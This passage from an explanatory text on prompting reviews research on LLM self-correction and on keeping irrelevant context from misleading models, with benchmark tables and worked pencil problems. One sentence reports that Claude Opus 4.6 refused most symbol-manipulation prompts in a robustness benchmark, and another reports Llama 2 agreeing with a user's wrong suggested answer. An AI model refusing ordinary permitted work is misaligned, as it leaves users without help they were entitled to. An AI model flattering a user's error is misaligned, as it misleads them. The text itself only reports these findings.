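MAKER handled mistakes by asking for the same move again and choosing by vote. Self-refinement instead shows the model its own answer and asks it to find and fix any mistakes. The method assumes that a model can recognise a mistake more easily than avoid one. This assumption holds for some tasks but has often failed on reasoning problems.

### Draft, criticise, revise

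Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave one model three jobs, each with its own prompt and examples:

1. **Draft.** The model receives the task and writes a first version.
2. **Feedback.** The model receives the task and its latest version, and writes comments. The examples in this prompt point to a particular phrase and propose a definite change.
3. **Revision.** The model receives the task with all earlier versions and comments, and writes a new version.

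A program repeats the last two steps until the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score, or until it reaches a set number of rounds, which was four in the experiments. In one example, the draft was a program that added up the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time. The model commented that this was slow and that the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2 would be better, then rewrote the program to use it.

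The last version normally counts as the result. With acronyms, however, a revision could improve one quality and damage another, so the program kept the version the model itself had scored highest.

The pencil problem shows how criticism can miss a mistake. The draft that gives 6 × 24 as 156 ends with 44 pencils. Checking that the parts add up doesn't reveal the error, because 90 + 22 + 44 = 156. To catch it, the model has to work out 6 × 24 again without relying on the draft.

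In Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model drafts an answer and then writes questions to check it, such as "What is 6 × 24?" It answers them separately, ideally in prompts that leave out the draft, and revises the draft to fit the answers. The method is best suited to answers with many separate facts. If someone asks for politicians born in Boston, the model can check each name by asking where that person was born.

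Reflexion, introduced by Shinn and colleagues in the same year, has the model try again from the start instead of editing its answer. The model attempts a task and receives a signal that it has failed, for example from a test that its program didn't pass. It writes a short note on what went wrong, and the next prompt includes the notes from earlier failures. The source of the signal matters a great deal. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the signal came from the game or the code interpreter in some Reflexion experiments, but from the correct answers in a question-answering test.

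### Where did Self-Refine help?

Madaan and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on seven tasks. The table shows how many points the scores rose.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing replies in a conversation | 27.2 | 19.8 | 49.2 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 21.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 |
| Making code more readable | 13.9 | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Writing text that contains 20 to 30 given words | 9.0 | 23.0 | 30.0 |
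| Inventing acronyms | 14.8 | 10.0 | 25.6 |
| Making code faster | 8.2 | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| Solving mathematical problems (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average gain is about 20 points, but the rows use different units. For conversation, the two scores behind each gain add up to 100, so they are evidently shares of comparisons won. GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6% of comparisons and its first drafts 25.4%. This 49-point gap shows a clear preference for the revisions, but it doesn't mean that 49 more replies in every hundred became good. The researchers themselves were the human judges, though they didn't know which method had produced each text.

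Self-Refine tested whether the gains came only from writing more drafts. ChatGPT wrote four drafts without feedback, and the judges still preferred the refined version to all four. Specific feedback also mattered for some tasks. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback and 0 with none.

In mathematics, a gain of 0.2 points is about three questions out of 1,319. The feedback step was the problem, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's comment was that everything looked good. When the researchers used the correct answers to tell the model which solutions needed revision, GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1% to 68.9% and GPT-4's from 92.9% to 93.8%. Of the 35 failures they examined in mathematics and code optimisation, 33% involved feedback that put the error in the wrong place, 61% involved feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix, and 6% occurred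 because the model applied good feedback incorrectly.

Self-Refine also needs a model that can follow the prompts. Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, could write first drafts, but when asked to revise them it often repeated them unchanged or made up a conversation. Accuracy on the mathematical problems rose from 24.2% to 40.5% when ChatGPT criticised and revised Vicuna's drafts, but that gain came from a better model's help rather than from self-refinement.

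### How many right answers can a model afford to spoil?

Revision can fix wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of its right ones, its new accuracy is

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Suppose *f* = 0.20 and *h* = 0.05. A model that starts at 50% loses 2.5 points and gains 10, so it rises to 57.5%. A model that starts at 80% loses 4 points and gains 4, so it stays at 80%. A model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%.

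Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the model's initial accuracy *a* equals *f*/(*f* + *h*), where *f* is the share of wrong answers it fixes and *h* is the share of right answers it spoils. In this example, that is 80%. For the same *f*, a more accurate model has to spoil a smaller share of its right answers for revision to help. A model that is right 95% of the time and fixes a fifth of its mistakes gains accuracy only if it spoils less than about 1% of its right answers.

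Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these rates for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The tasks were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (deciding whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations). The break-even points below are calculated from Zhang's counts.

| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoilt | Break-even point | Change in points |
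| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 89% | +7.3 |

Both Llama models fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one spoilt right answers at more than three times the larger one's rate, but its accuracy still rose 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose. The larger one became less accurate because it started above its break-even point, the accuracy at which revision spoils as many answers as it fixes.

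However, the small model's first score is suspiciously low. In the DynamicMind experiments, the same model scored about this low on mathematics only when it was prompted not to reason. Its first answers here probably either gave no reasoning or had format problems, so the "revision" may have been its first chance to work through the problem.

### The case against intrinsic self-correction

Several early papers reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning tasks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of those gains, including Reflexion's, depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The program compared each answer with the correct one and prompted the model to revise only if the answer was wrong. Right answers were never revised, so *h* is zero and accuracy cannot fall.

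Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this help. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Right answers decide when to stop | One unaided round | Two unaided rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
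| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question, so knowing which answers are wrong is especially helpful. A program that replaced GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random guesses among the untried options would reach about 88% accuracy after two rounds, close to the 89.7% that looked like successful self-correction.

The unaided results are strong evidence that these models didn't improve by revising their answers, but weaker evidence that revision always does harm. GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA followed the instruction "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems. With a more neutral instruction, Llama 2 still fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two rounds, but GPT-4 Turbo only fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, a difference of three answers on a sample of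 200 questions.

Huang and colleagues also questioned the baselines used to judge revision. A model that criticises and revises its answer produces several responses, so a fair comparison is self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and takes the most common one. They tested self-consistency against a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another. With nine responses each, self-consistency scored 88.2% on GSM8K and the debate scored 83.0%.

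A weak first prompt can also make revision seem more effective than it is. In one Self-Refine test, the model had to write text using given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that it had to use all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. Madaan and colleagues reported that revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt and got 81.8% without any revision, so much of the original gain came from making the task clear. Revising those better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

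Kamoi and colleagues turned such objections into conditions for a fair test. To show that a model can correct itself unaided, researchers must use the same model and information throughout, and the first answer must be the best the model can give with that information. A method that searches the web only while revising fails this test, because a search could have improved the first answer too. To show that self-correction is worth using, they must also check that it beats strong alternatives such as self-consistency.

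Their survey, which mainly covers work up to May 2024, found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks. It made an exception for tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as Chain-of-Verification's lists of separate facts. These findings don't rule out self-correction in later models.

### Is checking easier than solving?

For some problems, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. Graph colouring, for example, means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding a solution may take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass over the connections. This seems a good reason to expect that a model could correct itself.

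Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubted that the argument applies to language models. If a model mostly retrieves something similar to its training text, the amount of work a problem needs in theory may not determine which task is easier for the model. They tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, the Game of 24 and planning problems such as stacking blocks, with up to 15 rounds of criticism.

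In almost all of these domains, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own solutions than when it simply gave its first answer. It often rejected correct solutions. Performance improved substantially when a program that checks solutions without error provided the criticism instead, but detailed feedback from the program often helped no more than telling GPT-4 that its answer was wrong.

Stechly and colleagues then removed all feedback. They sent GPT-4 the original question repeatedly until the program accepted an answer, and this kept most of the gains. So the benefit came mainly from generating several attempts and checking them reliably, and the criticism apparently did little to improve GPT-4's answers.

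A later model, GPT-5-mini, still had difficulty finding errors in *LUCID* (2026), where it judged whether 1,000 steps of reasoning were sound. A round of correction raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7% by reducing false alarms from 144 to 76. The detailed figures imply that about 84 of the steps were unsound, and that the model caught 18 of them before correction and 17 after. A judge that called every step sound would have been about 91.6% accurate.

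A model can sometimes recognise an error in a user's message but fail to correct it in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. One model explained that 1 + 1 is 2 when a user's message said it was 3, but when its own reply began with the same false claim, it stopped without correcting it.

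Tsui defines a model's "blind spot" as the percentage by which its accuracy falls when a mistake is in its own reply instead of in the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is in the user's message, but only 20% of the time when the same mistake is in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%. The average for 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%.

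Tsui cautions that this figure comes from planted mistakes and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. When models were shown their own real mistakes as if a user had written them, they caught 4.3–10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of their own mistakes that models know enough to catch. It is unclear whether the models lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or failed to use it.

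Adding the word "Wait" after a planted mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. This raised DeepSeek V3's average accuracy across the tests from 56.7% to 90.2%, about the same as its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. The word seems to make the model continue with a correction when it would otherwise have stopped. But the benchmark contains only wrong text, so it doesn't measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. Users who don't know which answers are wrong need that measurement too.

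### Better feedback and better training

The case for revision is much stronger when the feedback brings in new information. If a program fails a test, the error message gives the model information that it couldn't reliably get by rereading its code. Huang and colleagues recommend using such feedback where it exists, and Kamoi and colleagues conclude that self-correction works with reliable external feedback.

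The model must also act on what it learns. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool to check whether the web addresses they cited worked. With GPT-5.1, 0.6% of the addresses in the final answers were dead. With GPT-5-nano, which had the same tool, 7.5% were dead, and the model kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds.

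*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much feedback matters across 1,000 problems in subjects that include law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items, and a response passes only if it meets every one. Over five turns, models either revised unaided or received the items that their last response had failed.

| Model | First response passes | After five turns unaided | After five turns with feedback |
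| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

The models could follow good instructions for revision. When they received only half of the checklist, they fixed the items on it but still struggled with the rest. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole checklist without being told which items it had failed, and passed 75.8% of the time after five turns. Lee and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the ability to identify what needs fixing.

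That conclusion is plausible, but the feedback may also reveal part of the content a good response needs, because the team wrote most of the checklists from reference answers. The strict scoring also hides small improvements, since a response that meets nine out of ten items counts as a failure.

Training is another way to improve revision. SCoRe, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, has a model make two attempts at a problem and uses reinforcement learning to reward it for improving on the first. This encourages the model to fix wrong answers and discourages it from making right ones wrong. A user can ask for the same behaviour with a prompt such as "check your work", but the prompt can't train the model to do it well.

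Training on examples of correction also helps. Tsui found that common sets of training conversations contain almost no places where a writer notices and corrects a mistake, while text from reasoning models contains many. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of those examples came from outside mathematics, yet the test problems were largely mathematical, so the model seems to have learned a general habit rather than new facts. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot for planted mistakes.

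In 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang used Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad without outside feedback on the proofs. In their method, the model writes a proof, searches it for errors with a strict checking prompt, and revises it. This loop repeats, and a proof is accepted only after it has passed the check several times.

The result shows that models can sometimes correct their reasoning. Part of the success presumably comes from selection, because the loop can discard a proof that keeps failing and start again. The loop also uses far more computation than a single request to review an answer.

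### What happens with newer models?

Zhang's 2026 results don't support revising answers by default. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Zhang also tried five revision prompts with 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least, while more forceful instructions to change the answer led models to change more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

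A system can revise only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained classifiers to pick these answers using signals in the first response, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show whether every classifier was tested only on new questions.

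Newer reasoning models also often keep a wrong first answer. *AhaPro* (2026) tests models on Chinese picture puzzles and compares the answer a model first favours in its reasoning with its final answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99 wrong first answers, with no net gain in accuracy. Qwen 3.8 Max's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 55.9%. The models made these corrections within a single response, so the results don't show how a separate request to revise would affect accuracy.

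Revision can still help when it is well informed. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) had a model propose an answer, comment on whether it was correct and then make a final choice. This consistently beat chain-of-thought prompting on questions that require combining information from several sources. However, every stage had the relevant passages in its prompt, so the model could check its answer against the evidence. The three stages also use more computation than a single answer.

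The most encouraging results come from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. One of their tasks was to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. As with graph colouring, a solution can be hard to find but is easy to check, because the model only has to put the values into the formula. They also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows accuracy before and after revision.

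| Model | Logical formulas | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

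On the formulas, every model improved and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4's failures on graph colouring therefore don't generalise to newer models on every problem that is easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all its right answers on the formulas but lost 38% of its right answers on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, so the effect of revision depends heavily on the task.

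Accuracy can also rise after revision mostly because the model guesses differently. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, Haiku's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. But only 2.5% of its answers were right both times, so it lost most of its original right answers and gained different ones. With five options, random guessing would score 20%, so a model that starts at 11% could improve just by switching answers.

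Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each BBEH task for how easily a model could check an answer. Revision tended to help more on tasks with higher ratings (a correlation of 0.65) and on tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). On tasks that rated low on both, such as recommending films, revision helped little or not at all. The study didn't compare revision with voting, which may be a better use of the extra computation on such tasks.

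## Does it help to pick out the relevant context first?

Suppose the pencil problem also mentions a price. A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils at 3 euros a box, gives 5 pencils to each of 18 pupils and puts a third of the rest in a cupboard. How many pencils are left? The answer is still 36, because the price doesn't affect the number of pencils. A model may use it anyway, for example by subtracting the 18 euros the boxes cost from the number of pencils.

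Context identification has the model pick out or rewrite the relevant parts of the input before it answers, to try to keep irrelevant text from misleading it. Irrelevant text has greatly reduced many models' accuracy, and such prompts often recover some of the loss. But in one comparison from 2024, telling the model to ignore irrelevant information worked about as well as having it rewrite the problem. Rewriting can also introduce new mistakes.

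### What one irrelevant sentence can do

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, a benchmark built from 100 GSM8K problems. It contains many versions of every problem, each with one added sentence that doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is now 24. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father.

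With chain-of-thought prompting, the GPT-3 model code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. It solved every altered version for only 6% of the problems. That is a very strict measure, because each problem had about 40 versions. A model that got each version right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would solve all 40 versions for only about 30% of the problems.

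Sentences on the same topic as the problem did the most harm. Accuracy was 63.1% with these and 80.7% with sentences on other topics, such as someone's shoe size.

Distraction may not explain the whole drop. Shi and colleagues chose problems that a model had already solved with at least one of their prompts. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and any change of wording could have turned them into failures.

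In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh-Vahid and colleagues (2024) made the added text harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Their GSM-NoOp problems contain statements that seem relevant but don't call for any calculation. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

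The table shows accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting for some of the models they tested, all from 2024.

| Model | Without the statement | With the statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models match problems to patterns in their training data instead of reasoning formally. The kiwi answers fit that explanation, since school problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need. But some of the statements are less clearly irrelevant. One problem is to find how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Both o1 models left the donated items out of the comparison, and a careful person might do the same.

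### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, built a new version with better controls. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Text added to the problem | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 95.0% |
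| A neutral clause without numbers | 94.1% |
| A neutral clause with the same numbers as the distracting one | 89.8% |
| A clause that requires another calculation | 91.2% |
| A distracting clause that requires no calculation | 78.0% |

The extra length barely lowered the score, and stray numbers lowered it by about 5 points. The distracting clause lowered it by 17 points, much more than a clause that made the problem harder did. This is good evidence that the model's main difficulty was identifying whether a statement required a calculation.

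Qu and Gomes also looked for where in the model the failure begins. They took problems that the model solved with the neutral clause but not with the distracting one, and copied its internal activity on the neutral version into its run on the distracting version, one layer at a time. Copying before layer 22 of 80 restored the right answer's probability to its level on the neutral version. By layer 36, copying had almost no effect.

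In separate experiments, the model's choice of operations formed between those two layers. The distracting clause therefore seems to disrupt that choice, while leaving the reading of the problem and the arithmetic mostly sound. Qu and Gomes found 134 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, that worked against the distraction. Doubling their output fixed 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for randomly chosen heads from other layers.

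Asking a model to check its arithmetic won't help much if the plan is at fault, as in the 185-kiwi answer, where every calculation is correct. Removing the distracting statement before the model plans its solution is more promising.

A model can also reach the right final answer by using irrelevant information. In the pencil problem, the boxes cost 18 euros and there are 18 pencils in the cupboard. A model that subtracted the price from the 54 remaining pencils, instead of the pencils in the cupboard, would still answer 36.

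In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed this by checking every step. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, represents each problem as a network in which each quantity links to those that depend on it. One route through the network leads to the answer, and a program adds distractors away from that route, so the researchers can vary the number of distractors and the number of steps separately.

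When the number of distractors in five-step problems rose from one to fifteen, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Accuracy on final answers stayed relatively high, so a user would get a wrong answer less often than these scores suggest.

Yang and colleagues also report that distractors do more harm when the solution has more steps, which is plausible. Their formula for this effect is less convincing. It makes the error rate proportional to a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of about 0.49 for Grok on five-step problems. Going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 3.8, but Grok's rose only from 57% to 81%.

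### Are newer models still easy to distract?

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from 2025 with three kinds of distracting text: a random document, a random conversation, and text that another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows the models' scores on AIME problems and on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents.

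| Model and benchmark | Nothing added | Random document | Random conversation | Text resembling the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME 2025 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MuSiQue | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
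| DeepSeek-R1, MuSiQue | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |

Random text usually lowered scores moderately. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a drop of 6 or 7 points there is about two problems. Text resembling the question did much more damage in some cases, but no model was the worst affected on every benchmark. This kind of text lowered Gemini's score by 50 points on MuSiQue and by fewer than 5 on AIME, while DeepSeek-R1 lost more on AIME than on MuSiQue.

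The paper's headline drop of "up to 80%" is for an 8-billion-parameter model, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest drop was 38.3%. Both figures are relative changes in a harmonic mean over eleven tests, which gives most weight to the lowest scores. The small model's ordinary average fell by 45%.

Language may also matter. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that distractors lowered the accuracy of reasoning models on Bangla math problems by 14.2 to 19.9 points. These models did better than standard ones but used about five times as many tokens. *BanglaMATH* (2025) gives examples in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 used irrelevant details in their solutions.

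Models from late 2025 and 2026 seem more robust, though the evidence is indirect. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) transforms the text of AIME problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, largely because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols.

*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) added superfluous steps to the reasoning supplied to GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.2's accuracy stayed at 99%, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 100% to 96%. Neither test added irrelevant facts to the problem itself. Still, strong models can evidently reason correctly despite a lot of clutter, so I expect context identification to matter less for them on short problems than it did for models from 2022 to 2024.

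### What can a prompt change?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant information, without removing any from the input. Shi and colleagues added the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions," which raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM-IC from 72.4% to 77.8%. Using a worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence instead raised it to 76.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1% but used about 20 times as much computation.

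Examples don't always help. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a prompt with eight solved problems that contained similar distracting statements, and its accuracy on GSM-NoOp stayed the same.

Other prompts have the model rewrite the input. They fall into four groups, which the table illustrates with the pencil problem.

| Approach | What the model might write before it solves the problem |
| --- | --- |
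| Filter | A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils, gives 5 pencils to each of 18 pupils and puts a third of the rest in a cupboard. |
| Extract | Relevant facts: 6 boxes of 24; 18 pupils get 5 each; a third of the rest goes into the cupboard. |
| Restate | The school starts with 6 × 24 pencils. It then gives away 18 × 5. Of the pencils that remain, it stores a third. How many has it neither given away nor stored? |
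| Abstract | Someone starts with a stock of items, gives some away and sets aside a fraction of the remainder. Find what is left. |

### Filtering

*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) describes a way to filter context using two model calls. The first prompts the model to rewrite the context *x* as *x*′, leaving out the parts that could harm the answer. The second prompts it to answer using *x*′ in place of *x*. Despite its name, the method changes only the text the model receives, not how attention works inside the model.

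For the pencil problem, the first call would contain the version with the price and an instruction such as "Rewrite this problem, leaving out anything that doesn't affect the answer". A good reply would be:

> **Context:** A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils, gives 5 pencils to each of 18 pupils and puts a third of the rest in a cupboard.
>
> **Question:** How many pencils are left?

The second call would contain only this reply. The model can't subtract 18 euros from the pencils, because the price is no longer in its input.

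Filtering can also remove opinions. In an example from Candussio, a user asks a factual question about an American actor and suggests an answer. Llama 2 70B replied, "Yes, you are correct!" when the prompt included this opinion, but answered correctly once it was removed. According to Candussio, the method beat ordinary prompting at answering questions, solving mathematical word problems and writing long answers when the tasks contained opinions or irrelevant text.

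I3C, a method from 2024, has the model name the conditions it should ignore and leaves the original wording in place. This is safer if the model misjudges what is relevant, but the distracting text can still influence the answer.

### Extracting

Thread of Thought, a 2023 method for long and disorganised inputs, has the model summarise the text part by part before answering. A similar prompt has the model copy out the evidence it needs and then solve the problem from those passages.

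Least-to-most prompting can also help a model pick out relevant context, because a good subquestion directs it to the facts it needs. Shi and colleagues tested it on questions about football reports, which naturally contain a lot of irrelevant detail. The accuracy of code-davinci-002 was 67.4% with chain-of-thought prompting and 73.4% with least-to-most prompting. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised each figure by about one percentage point.

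However, irrelevant details can end up in the subquestions. In one GSM-IC problem, Maria uses an 8-dollar bar of soap every 2 months, and her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. The correct answer for Maria's yearly spending on soap is 48 dollars. With least-to-most prompting, the model's first subquestion was how much she spends on soap "every 10 months", and its final answer was 960 dollars.

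### Restating

In *Look Before You Leap*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) had models split a problem into short segments and rephrase each one before solving it, a method they call Problem Elaboration Prompting. It can help even when every fact is relevant, because it brings out conditions that are easy to miss. In one example, Bobby has 5 fewer than 3 times as many video games as Brian, who "has 20 video games but lost 5 right before the comparison was made". With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model overlooked the lost games and answered 55. After restating the problem, it used 15 games for Brian and correctly answered 40.

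On 1,000 GSM-IC problems, the method raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) from 76.7% to 83.0%. But the sentence about ignoring irrelevant information raised it to 83.2% on its own, and combining the sentence with the restatement raised it to 87.7%. When the prompt also contained a worked example, accuracy was 88.4% with the sentence alone and 87.1% with the restatement added.

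Results on ordinary problems were mixed. An older GPT-3.5 model improved from 50.2% to 60.1% on GSM8K, but GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 82.6% to 82.0%. The newer model gained 4.6 points on SVAMP, another set of word problems, but lost 2.4 points on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

Rephrase and Respond, a 2023 prompt, has the model reword and expand the question before answering. Re-reading repeats the question in the prompt. In Greenblatt's tests, dummy Latin text helped Claude Opus 4.5 as much as repetition did, so a gain from repetition doesn't necessarily mean that the model understood the question better the second time.

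### Abstracting

In Step-Back Prompting (Zheng et al., 2023), the model states the general concept or principle behind a question before answering it. *Forest for the Trees* (Liao, Hu et al., 2025) goes further with Overarching Prompting. The model first describes the whole problem in general terms, then outlines a strategy without calculations, and finally solves the original problem step by step.

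In one physics example, the model had to find the least work a heat pump needs to deliver 15,000 joules indoors at 27°C when it is 7°C outside. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model put the Celsius temperatures into a ratio without converting them to kelvin and chose 2,000 joules. With Overarching Prompting, it first described the general situation and named the relevant laws of thermodynamics, then chose 1,000 joules. This is correct because the temperatures are 280 and 300 kelvin, and 15,000 × (1 − 280/300) = 1,000.

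On college physics questions, Llama 3 70B scored 66.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, 66.5% with Step-Back Prompting and 70.6% with Overarching Prompting. Overarching Prompting's gain is about four questions on a test of roughly 100. On GSM8K, it raised ChatGPT's score from 79.1% to 81.3%, while Step-Back Prompting made no difference. The difference between subjects makes sense, because school mathematics rarely requires a principle that the model has to be reminded of. The gains are modest and come from 2024 models, and the prompts needed worked examples for each kind of task.

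### When the model answers a changed question

In all four approaches, the new text can leave out a needed fact or add a false one, and the model may then solve a different problem without any sign of the error. If the rewritten pencil problem changed "a third of the rest" to "a third of the pencils", the model would subtract 48 pencils for the cupboard instead of 18. It would answer 6, and each step would look correct.

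Liao and colleagues found almost exactly this mistake with Problem Elaboration Prompting. In one problem, Mrs Harrington buys 12 boxes of 20 oranges and gives away 4 boxes. The problem continues, "Then she kept 1/4 of the oranges and sold the rest." The restatement dropped the word "then", so GPT-3.5 Turbo took a quarter of all 240 oranges instead of the remaining 160. It answered that she sold 100, but the right answer is 120.

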